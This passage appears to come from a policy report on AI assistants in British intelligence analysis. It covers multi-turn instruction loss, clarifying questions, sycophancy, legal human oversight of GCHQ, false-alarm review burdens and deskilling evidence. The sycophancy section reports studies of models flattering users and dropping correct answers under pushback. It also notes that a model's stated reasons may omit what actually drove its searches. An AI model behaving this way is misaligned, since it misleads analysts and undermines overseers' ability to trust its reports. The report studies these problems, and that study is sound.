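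The assistant can now search the shipping records or ask her first. If the right search saves her an hour, the wrong one wastes half an hour, and answering a question takes her five minutes, then searching at once saves 47 minutes on average and asking first saves 55. With these numbers, the assistant should ask unless its best guess is more than about 94 per cent likely to be right.

The hidden goal in the original game never changes, which is a serious limitation for intelligence work. If the analyst opens three records that each point to shipments as strongly as the first, the odds in favour of shipments reach 216 to 1. If she then switches to the owners and opens a file that points just as strongly the other way, the odds still favour shipments by 36 to 1. A practical system would have to give old behaviour less weight, but then it might mistake a short detour for a new goal.

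### When the goal arrives in pieces

People can tell a language model what they want, but they often leave things out and add them later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces and having another language model play a user who revealed at most one piece per message. One instruction asks how long a boy needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, but a model that replies before the message about melting will probably answer three.

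On average, the 15 models scored 39 per cent lower when the instruction came in pieces over several messages. Listing the same pieces in one message lowered their scores by only about 5 per cent, so the rewording explains little of the drop. With the pieces spread over several messages, the models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between a model's good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. An analyst could therefore infer little about the next conversation from one that went well.

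The task most like an analyst's was summarising about twenty documents, with citations, to answer a query. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 26.5 out of 100 when given the full instruction at once and 13.3 when given it in pieces.

Laban and colleagues say the models failed because they answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then built on their own wrong answers. The models also gave too little weight to the middle of a conversation, where an analyst might change their question.

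The researchers think real conversations would go worse, because their simulated user always supplied everything the model needed. But a real user might be better at correcting wrong assumptions, since she can object as soon as she sees one.

Newer models have improved only slightly. When the team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average drop shrank from 39 to 33 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python programming. Laban expects steeper drops when users change their minds midway, which the test did not include. On MultiChallenge, a separate test of long conversations, Scale Labs reported a top score of 65.67 for Gemini 3 Pro and 63.41 for GPT-5.1 Thinking.

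Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, came closer to intelligence work by having models search a collection of documents as the clues arrived. Across ten models and 1.5 million simulated conversations, answers were 11.7 per cent worse on average than when the whole question came at once. The loss grew to 16.3 per cent when the search used only the latest message. Answers were still worse when the system had found all the supporting passages, so better searching would not fix the whole problem.

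The highest-scoring model, OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, lost 5.4 points when questions arrived in pieces over a conversation. Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7, although its results became almost twice as variable. GCHQ could not have predicted this from the models' scores on complete questions, so it would need to test them on questions that arrive in pieces, and preferably on ones that change. All the tests described here predate the newest models.

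### Teaching a model to ask

The obvious way to learn what a person wants is to ask, but language models have seldom asked clarifying questions. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the usual training, which rewards each reply separately. A full answer tends to score better than a question, even if the answer is based on a guess.

Their alternative rewards a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. The model drafts a reply, and a second language model, playing a user with a particular goal, continues the conversation for a few turns. Software then scores the whole conversation for success at the task, subtracts a penalty for length and adds a third model's rating of how engaging it was. The average score over several continuations becomes the reward for the original reply. A question that achieves nothing immediately can receive a high reward if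 it leads to a better answer two turns later.

To see whether real people benefited, Wu and colleagues recruited 201 online workers to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an AI assistant. Some used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and others used a version with the new training. The training raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. A third group used the original model with an instruction to ask questions. Its questions were often unnecessary, and one participant complained of getting the same ones "over and over".

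The participants liked the results more, but they were rating their own documents, and an independent reader might not have agreed. Writing a blog post is also an easy test, because the writer decides what counts as right.

A model can learn to ask too many questions. On a separate set of questions, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 15 per cent of the ambiguous ones and the CollabLLM model on 53 per cent. But when the question was clear, CollabLLM failed to answer directly 28 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for GPT-4o. At those rates, CollabLLM would choose correctly between asking and answering more often than GPT-4o only if more than about 38 per cent of questions were ambiguous. Analysts might still prefer it, since a needless question takes a few seconds and a wrong guess could lead an agent to search the private messages of people unconnected to the case.

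Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, dealt with both problems in turn. They first trained five small models on conversations in which the assistant waited, or asked for a missing detail, until it had enough information. This made the models too hesitant, so the researchers then trained each model to match, when a problem came in pieces, its own answers to problems given in full. On school mathematics, the models recovered 92 to 100 per cent of their performance on full problems, so they evidently already had the ability. Unlike a school problem, however, which becomes complete at a definite point, a mystery about a company owner's intentions may never be complete.

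### Keeping a memory of the task

An investigation may last for weeks, and an assistant can use only what is in its current input. Developers therefore store earlier messages and retrieve the relevant ones, or condense a long history. Either method can lose a remark that explained what the analyst wanted.

*MIRAGE* (2026) tested how well assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 remained fairly stable, but the performance of the models with downloadable weights fell by between 43 and more than 98 per cent. Shortening the history helped some of these models recover a little, but one continued to decline. This matters for an agency that wants to run models on its own secure computers, where downloadable models are the easiest to install.

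Repeating earlier information helps too. In Laban and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 59 when instructions came in pieces and 65 when every message repeated the earlier ones. A final message restating everything raised the score to 77, still below the 93 it scored with the original instruction. Handa and Azad found that repetition could close the gap completely, but only with search systems that first picked out the names or keywords in a question. *SeDT* (2026) describes another approach, in which software rebuilds a single instruction from the whole conversation before the model starts work.

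For an analyst, the simplest version might be a short statement of the current question that stays on her screen. She could correct it when the AI has misunderstood, and replace it when the minister asks something new. According to The Decoder, the researchers similarly suggest that when a conversation goes wrong, users have the model summarise all the requests and then start a new conversation from the summary.

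### Several people and several agents

A written statement becomes more useful as a team grows. One analyst and one agent form a single pair, but three analysts and four agents form 21 possible pairs. Small losses also add up. If each handover between agents preserves 95 per cent of the analyst's conditions, about 81 per cent remain after four handovers.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 ways that systems of several AI agents fail. In some, agents withheld information that others needed, ignored what another agent had told them, or went ahead without asking for clarification. So an agent that understands the analyst perfectly may still give the next agent a misleading task.

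Adding people raises a different problem, because their goals may differ. In the trading-company case, the analyst wants a conclusion by four o'clock, the linguist wants to mark every doubtful phrase, and a lawyer wants the team to open as few private messages as possible. The two-player game does not cover this, since it has only one person with one goal. An agent that learned from all three might settle on a compromise that none of them would accept. The organisation has to decide whose instructions take priority, and the agent needs that decision in its context.

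There is little evidence on how to arrange such teams. Dstl's guide repeats questions from earlier research about their ideal size and mix, and about whether members should work in sequence, separately or back and forth. CREST's *Human–AI Teaming*, a British project led by Lorraine Hope at the University of Portsmouth, plans to use simulated scenarios designed with security practitioners, but has not published any results yet. CHART could add evidence by studying real teams at GCHQ, since most experiments have paired one person with one AI.

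### An assistant that agrees too readily

An assistant that models its user well may learn what she believes as well as what she wants to know. Suppose half of the 36 relevant messages about the trading company suggest a delivery and half suggest a cancelled order. The analyst suspects a delivery, so she opens the messages that suggest one first. The assistant treats her choices as a guide to relevance, and eight of the next ten messages it lists suggest a delivery. The list now favours her theory four to one, and her next choices will skew it further.

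Language models have a well-documented tendency to flatter users. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that assistants often gave up correct answers when a user questioned them. Anthropic's Claude 1.3, long since replaced, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Training on human ratings is part of the cause, because people tend to prefer replies that match their views.

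Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found the same preference in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments on personal conflicts, participants who received flattering replies became more convinced they were in the right, but they also rated those replies as better and trusted the model more. The experiments did not involve intelligence questions, but the finding is a problem for any agency that plans to choose its tools by asking analysts which ones they like.

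It is also a reason to be careful with CollabLLM's method, which rewards engagement as well as success. The results so far are reassuring on this point, although nobody in the study had a false theory for the assistant to challenge. One participant said the original model, without the new training, "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while users of the trained version praised it for raising things they had not thought of.

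Intelligence agencies have long tried to counter the same weakness in people. Isaac Ben-Israel, an Israeli scholar discussed in Dstl's guide, argued that analysts should try to disprove their ideas instead of looking for support. Dstl thinks this is too narrow as a general rule, since a soldier who sees an enemy raise a gun has no time to test alternatives. An analyst with a day to write an assessment usually has time to test them.

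Assistants could do some of the disproving. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had a language model raise objections while groups made decisions with advice from another AI. They found signs that groups relied on the advice more appropriately when the model argued against it.

Constant disagreement can also do harm. The assistant that Jones and colleagues instructed to argue against students' answers talked many students out of correct ones. People may also learn to ignore someone who objects to everything. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a person who really disagreed stimulated better thinking in a group than one who was playing devil's advocate.

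It might be better to give the assistant the analyst's question but not her theory. It needs to know that she is asking about a delivery, and for which minister, but not that she expects the answer to be yes. Her theory will often show in her wording and her choice of files, so the agency would have to test how much it affects the assistant's findings. It could run the same case twice, once with a note that the analyst suspects a delivery and once with a note that she doubts it. If the assistant selects different messages or reaches a different conclusion, its findings depend partly on what she already thought.

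## Which decisions should stay with people, and who answers for them?

British law reserves some decisions in GCHQ's work for people. A minister must personally decide to issue an interception warrant, and a judge must normally approve it before it takes effect. The law restricts automation far less once intercepted messages reach GCHQ. An AI system may choose which of them an analyst reads and draft what she tells the minister.

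### Approving, supervising and reviewing

A person can approve each of an AI system's actions in advance, supervise the system with the power to stop it, or review its actions afterwards. Engineers often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop".

Approval gives a person the most control over any single action, but the work can go no faster than she can review it. If an agent proposes 300 searches for one investigation and she spends two minutes on each, she needs ten hours. Supervision removes that limit but lets some mistakes through. Suppose a defensive agent blocks 20 connections a minute, and its supervisor takes three minutes to realise that it is cutting off a hospital's own staff. It will have blocked 60 connections before she stops it.

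A later review can't prevent the harm, but the reviewer has time to think and can compare many cases. She may notice that an agent keeps searching the messages of employees' relatives, which nobody would see from a single request. This requires good records. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees how GCHQ and about 600 other public bodies use covert powers. In its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, warned that when agencies examine datasets held by other organisations, auditing who looked at what may often be technically impossible, or unwise because it would leave a record of the people an agency is interested in.

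An agency can combine all three on one system. It might let an AI agent search public company records freely, pause it after 50 searches, and require approval before it opens any private message. The choice should depend on both how fast the system works and how easily someone could undo a mistake. An engineer can restore a wrongly blocked connection in a minute, for example, while detaining a traveller by mistake can't be undone.

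### Which stage to automate

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The table applies this model to the imaginary trading company.

| Stage | What AI could do | What a person could keep |
|---|---|---|
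| Gathering | Turn the question into searches and run them | Setting which data the searches may cover |
| Analysing | Filter and translate messages, draft an assessment | Checking the originals and judging the salesman's honesty |
| Deciding | List options for the minister | Choosing whether to impose sanctions |
| Acting | Prepare notices to banks | Issuing them and hearing appeals |

If the first two stages are automated and the last two are left to people, which is the obvious plan, a person acting on a faulty analysis may still do as much harm as a machine would. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) describes a recent case from IPCO's report for 2025. GCHQ was using a method of target discovery, which means finding previously unknown people who may be of intelligence interest. It didn't know that one internet application worked in an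 unusual way that made the method unreliable. Innocent people came under suspicion of terrorism-related crime. In five stops at ports or airports, officers detained people, downloaded the contents of their devices and took biometric data.

IPCO's account, as Martin reports it, is a good illustration even though it does not mention AI. The final human decision gave little protection against an earlier mistake, because an officer at an airport cannot test how GCHQ linked an online account to a suspect.

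### Warrants

GCHQ's main powers to intercept communications come from the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A minister, usually the foreign secretary in GCHQ's case, must decide that a warrant is necessary for a purpose such as national security, and that the intrusion is proportionate to what it should achieve. A Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, then reviews that decision before the warrant is issued. Officials call this the double lock. For some urgent warrants, the judge's review comes shortly after the warrant is issued.

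In 2024, the commissioners approved 3,058 of 3,059 targeted interception warrants and all 27 bulk interception warrants. Across all types of application and all the bodies they oversee, they refused 13. These figures could reflect careful applications or lenient commissioners. The refusals understate the commissioners' influence, because they asked for clarification in 93 other cases and some applicants then revised their requests.

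A bulk warrant lists the "operational purposes" for which GCHQ staff may examine the communications it covers. IPCO found that the agencies rely on the full list of purposes in the vast majority of their bulk warrants, and that nobody has ever applied to modify one. IPCO has been discussing with the government whether the purposes could be more specific. The minister and the judge therefore approve broad purposes well before anyone knows which messages an AI system will pick out.

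The analyst makes the narrower judgement and must be able to justify what she selects. The rules suit a person who chooses one search at a time, so they fit AI agents badly. If an agent runs 300 searches and the analyst writes a single justification for all of them, an inspector can't tell from it whether a particular search was proportionate. The agent could write a justification for each search, but a model's stated reasons may leave out what actually led it to run the search.

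Inspectors look at such details. MI5's reported errors with bulk personal datasets, large collections of information mostly about people of no intelligence interest, rose from 43 in 2023 to 113 in 2024. MI5 had begun to audit its staff's justifications more strictly, and most of the errors were typing mistakes. GCHQ's reported errors across all its powers rose from 59 to 116. Most of that increase was in bulk interception, where IPCO attributed the rise to better reporting and internal reviews. IPCO found no systemic failure at any of the agencies.

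In 2024, Parliament created a separate regime for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. A draft government code suggested that using a dataset to build and test machine-learning models might help to show that it qualified. IPCO agreed that the intended use was relevant, but thought that training some models might count against including a dataset. For example, a list of company directors is public, but using it to train a model that predicts who will commit a crime could intrude considerably on the directors' privacy.

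### Inspectors and the tribunal

IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024, 36 of them at the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. In March 2025, it announced that during these visits it mainly wants to learn whether AI increases the number of people the authorities can investigate, and how it changes the intrusion on their privacy (IPCO, 2025). The inspectors' remit includes AI that helps with warrant applications, analyses the resulting data or manages its deletion, even when the AI is a feature of ordinary office software. IPCO is also exploring AI tools for its own work, but has said it will keep a person in the loop and will not hand its decisions to the tools.

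IPCO's job has grown, but its budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4 per cent lower than the year before. In October 2024 it went from 15 Judicial Commissioners working 90 days a year each to 13 working 80, which cut their total days by 23 per cent. IPCO said this would not reduce the service for authorisations. In IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report*, Leveson called constrained resources a persistent concern and said that overseeing AI demanded more technical expertise.

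Oversight also depends on access to documents. In 2023 the then foreign secretary refused to let Leveson see certain documents, the first time any public authority had done so. Leveson challenged the decision and received the documents in September 2024.

Individuals can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears claims that an agency has used its powers unlawfully. It can award compensation, cancel a warrant or order an agency to destroy material. Most people whose messages an agency examines never learn of it, so few have a reason to complain. If an AI flagged someone's private message and an analyst dismissed the flag five minutes later, that person would almost certainly never know.

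### An opportunity to intervene

The *Data Protection Act 2018* separately bars GCHQ from relying entirely on automated processing of personal data to make a decision that significantly affects someone. There are exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions that the law requires or authorises. Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision".

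The test for the police and most other organisations is stricter. The same reform, in the part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 on *Data protection and privacy*, treats their decisions as automated unless there is "meaningful human involvement". The official who must approve 500 machine recommendations in a day has an opportunity to reject each one, so on a plain reading his decisions would pass the test for GCHQ even if he never looked at the evidence, but they might well fail the test for the police. A court could still rule that the test for GCHQ requires a realistic opportunity.

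Under the act's rules on *Intelligence services processing*, an agency that makes an entirely automated decision authorised by law must tell the person affected as soon as reasonably practicable. That person then has a month to ask the agency to reconsider or to make a new decision with human involvement, and the agency has a month to respond. But the same part of the act lifts all these duties, including the ban on entirely automated decisions, where national security requires it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, notes in its guidance that agencies using the exemption must still process data lawfully.

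The rule also leaves out much of what AI does in intelligence work. An AI filter that shows an analyst one message and hides another has probably not made a decision that significantly affects anyone, though the message it shows may lead to an investigation that does. GCHQ's 2021 commitment to have people review AI conclusions about individuals therefore goes further than the law, and GCHQ could presumably withdraw it without Parliament's approval.

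The division of powers between the two regulators also leaves a gap. An agency need not report a serious data breach to the Information Commissioner if the breach also counts as an error under the Investigatory Powers Act. The agency reports it instead to IPCO, which has no power to enforce data protection law. Leveson has asked the government to look at this.

### A thousand false alarms

None of these rules sets how long a person must spend checking an AI's output. Suppose GCHQ has 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 matter. A tool finds 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It flags about 1,090 messages, of which 90, or roughly one in twelve, matter. An analyst who spends five minutes on each flagged message needs about 91 hours to review them all, more than two weeks of full-time work.

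If her manager wants an answer by the end of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she has 25 seconds for each flag. A person would still have reviewed every one, and the records could look the same in both cases.

Careful review leaves errors too. If she keeps 95 per cent of the right flags and rejects 95 per cent of the wrong ones, she passes on about 86 messages that matter and 50 that don't, so more than a third of what she reports is wrong. A second reader could remove most of those 50 in about 11 hours, provided he did not repeat her mistakes.

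Neither reader will see the ten messages that the tool missed. Whoever set its threshold, the score at which it flags a message, accepted roughly that number of misses in advance. A lower threshold might find 95 of the 100 but wrongly flag 1 per cent of the rest. The analyst would then have to review about 10,100 messages, and finding the five extra useful ones would take some 750 more hours. This trade-off is among the most important decisions in the process, and an engineer may have made it months earlier for reasons that no analyst has read.

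In its *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts, suggests asking who may change a model's settings and when, whether there are too many results for people to inspect, and whether a person makes a judgement before one result triggers further data collection. These questions are advice, and the panel makes clear that they are neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality.

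The panel built on a framework by Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) for judging how far automated analysis intrudes on privacy. Human review also intrudes. In the example, an analyst reads about 1,000 private messages unrelated to her investigation, only because the tool wrongly flagged them. The panel therefore suggests that an agency check whether human inspection is minimal as well as feasible. People who want more oversight and people who want more privacy might disagree about how many flagged messages she should open.

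### Does human oversight work?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the American researcher Ben Green, examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human input. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies require. He thought the policies could even do harm, by making governments comfortable with faulty systems and letting vendors and agencies shift responsibility to the human overseers.

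A more recent experiment supports part of this. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 2025), about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Discrimination is hard to see in a single case, so the professionals may have lacked the right information more than they lacked care.

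One reply to Green is that oversight fails under particular conditions, which an agency can change. The 2026 experiments on trust and explanations suggest that oversight improves when people get feedback after each case and have the source documents already on the screen. The evidence for training is weaker. None of these experiments tested someone who approves hundreds of flags a day for months, so they are only a starting point for designing such a job.

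Another reply is that someone must still be able to explain a decision, however accurate the machine. That is fair, but an analyst who has spent 25 seconds on a flag may have no reason to give except the tool's score.

Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the task and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works, then submit both to public review before using the system. GCHQ could not publish everything this would require, but it could give the evidence to IPCO or to the committee of parliamentarians that scrutinises the agencies in private. It could easily test human oversight of the flagging tool by planting known mistakes among the flags and measuring how many the reviewers caught when given 25 seconds, one minute and five minutes per flag.

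### Who answers for a mistake

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the American anthropologist Madeleine Elish, is the best-known account of how the wrong person can be blamed for a failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had disconnected after the aircraft's speed sensors iced over, and the pilots lost control. Much of the public discussion centred on their errors, although they had to take over in a confusing situation from a system that normally did most of the flying.

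An analyst who approves a mistaken flag after 25 seconds is in a similar position. Her name is on the record, but the names of the people who bought the tool, set its threshold and fixed her deadline may not be. It would be fairer to record who made those decisions too. She would then answer for misreading a message she had time to read, and her managers would answer for how much time she had. The engineer who chose the threshold, or the official who approved it, would answer for the ten missed messages.

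That would establish who is responsible inside GCHQ. Outside it, the agency answers to IPCO for obeying the law, and ministers answer to Parliament. IPCO must tell a person about an error if it caused them significant harm or prejudice and telling them is in the public interest. IPCO found no such errors in 2024 and four in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026).

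But an error in this legal sense means a failure to comply with the rules, and an AI system can be wrong even when everyone has followed them. Martin reports that in the airport case IPCO accepted that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem, observing that "intelligence can sometimes simply be wrong". That defence should be harder to use for AI. GCHQ can predict that a language model will mistranslate some messages, and can measure how often, even though it can't predict which ones. If it hasn't measured the error rate, a mistranslation is partly a management failure.

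### Where to draw the line

Many people in and around government want a person to be responsible for every consequential decision, and a British intelligence chief repeated that demand in December 2026. They argue that anyone the state detains or puts under surveillance deserves a decision from someone who can explain it and change it. But it is hard to define which decisions are consequential. Imposing sanctions obviously is, while discarding a message seems trivial but can be consequential if the message was important.

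People who work on cyber defence reply that an attack can do its damage before anyone reads the first alert. GCHQ has accepted this exception since 2021, and its planned national defence capability depends on it. The practical alternative is for a person to decide in advance which systems an agent may disconnect and for how long. These limits matter because an attacker may try to trigger the defences, for instance by faking traffic from a hospital so that the agent cuts the hospital off. If every block expired after ten minutes unless a person renewed it, a successful trick would do less harm.

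The two sides could probably agree on that arrangement. Blocking a connection for ten minutes is easy to reverse and seldom involves a judgement about a particular person. Adding someone to a list of terrorism suspects is harder to reverse and does involve such a judgement, and an agency rarely has to do it within seconds.

Civil liberties groups are instead concerned about the surveillance itself. Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* argued that some of the British government's powers should not exist in a democratic society and that the others lack adequate safeguards. In November 2026, the group followed this with *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, which argues that new AI tools may change surveillance as much as the spread of the unencrypted internet did in the 1990s. Its accompanying report on the UK concludes that the Investigatory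 Powers Act leaves serious gaps and that the agencies can claim exemptions from data protection, human rights and equality law. The agencies disclose so little that much of the group's account of how they use AI is inference, as the group acknowledges by writing "likely".

The government says the powers protect the public. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, defended them on those grounds in the same month, EconoTimes reported. Leveson has said that other countries treat Britain's oversight system as a benchmark.

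The flagging example shows why better AI could increase the concern. Without the tool, one analyst would need about 50 years to read a million messages at five minutes each, so a shortage of analysts limits how many people an agency can watch. With it, the analyst reads only the 1,090 flagged messages, which takes 91 hours. IPCO raises the same issue when it asks whether AI increases the number of people under investigation. Checking the flagged messages more carefully would not satisfy Privacy International, because GCHQ would still hold the other 998,910.

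## Does working with AI weaken skill and critical thinking?

People who let an AI do a task they are still learning tend to learn less. Whether experienced people lose skills they already have is much less certain, because studies of doctors have had conflicting results.

AI could weaken an analyst's abilities in several ways. Someone who has read Chinese messages for ten years may become slower and less accurate at reading them after relying on machine translation, an effect known as deskilling. A recruit who has always had the translations may never learn to read the originals, which some researchers call never-skilling. Either of them may also leave some of their thinking to the tool and check its translations less carefully than they could, which psychologists call cognitive offloading.

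*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the easiest of these problems to see, because the person did better in earlier assessments. A recruit who never learned the skill has no earlier score for comparison.

The worry is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that an automated plant still needs an operator for the emergencies its designers couldn't automate. These are the hardest part of the job, and the operator has little recent practice because the machine does the rest. The first operators could cope because they had run the plant by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. An analyst who has to catch a translation model's mistakes is in much the same position.

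### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

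The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The margin of error on that six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Something other than AI may have caused the decline. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

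A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using the software, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software, but showed no clear lasting gain or loss after they stopped using it.

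The two results differ less than they appear to. The Norwegian margin of error includes a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. By then they also had over a year's more practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the AI is removed. In that case, the Polish study may have measured a change in attention more than a lost skill. Zhou describes an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on. An analyst used to highlighted passages might stop scanning the rest of a document, but she would probably recover faster than if she had forgotten the language it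 was written in.

A longer Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues covered more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years at one hospital. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the doctors did not get worse at working without AI, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The research team included developers of the software. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors had found invasive cancers more than twice as often without the AI as with it. It suggested that the software may distract them with trivial growths. The study did not randomly assign patients, so the cause of this difference is uncertain.

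An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. Deskilling among experts remains a plausible risk, but nobody has measured it over a period close to the length of a career.

### Failing to learn one

The evidence about learners is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a code library that was new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

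The programmers with AI scored on average 4.15 marks lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives it as 17 per cent. They finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need when they check an AI's work.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the programmers to see how they used the assistant.

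| How programmers used the AI | Number of people | Average minutes | Average quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Had it find or fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 | 86 |

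Those who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored far higher on the quiz. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the keenest learners may have chosen to ask about concepts. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and employs Tamkin, publicised the result and called it only a first step.

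*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in three larger experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people practised fractions with or without GPT-5, then tried three problems alone. Those who had used GPT-5 solved 57 per cent of the problems, while the others solved 74 per cent.

That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded people who did badly during practice, and the AI could help weak participants avoid exclusion. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used a test taken beforehand instead, and the gap shrank. People who had used AI solved 71 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for people without it. Those who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without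 AI.

Participants who had lost access to the AI were also more likely to skip problems, though in the second experiment this difference could be due to chance. Their pay didn't depend on getting answers right, so the experiments may partly measure how willing people were to keep working on fractions. An analyst working on a real threat has much more reason to persist.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar effect in a logic-puzzle experiment. People who had asked a simulated AI for help did worse once they no longer had access to it. Their performance depended more on how much of the reasoning they had done themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

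Longer studies also give little sign that the benefits of AI outlast access to it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD synthesis that included several studies in which people did better with generative AI but had no advantage, and were sometimes worse, once they lost access. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which undergraduates had lasting losses after AI-assisted coursework.

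### Thinking less about the task

People can use their skills less without losing them. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025). Those with more confidence in their own skills used critical thinking to check the AI's answers, refine them and combine them with other material.

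The survey can't show that AI caused the difference, since people who dislike checking may also be more willing to trust AI. Thinking less critically isn't always a problem either, because some tasks people use AI for, such as tidying up a routine email, need little critical thought.

The workers also judged their own thinking, which people do badly. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* describes experiments in which ChatGPT helped people score higher on logical reasoning, but they overestimated how well they had done. Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions are better evidence because they measured behaviour. People almost stopped admitting ignorance once they could consult an AI.

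Offloading work to AI could lead to deskilling over time. An analyst who has a model summarise one long report loses almost no skill. If she does the same with every report for three years, she may no longer be good at spotting what a summary has left out, even though each decision to save time was reasonable.

### Evidence from security work

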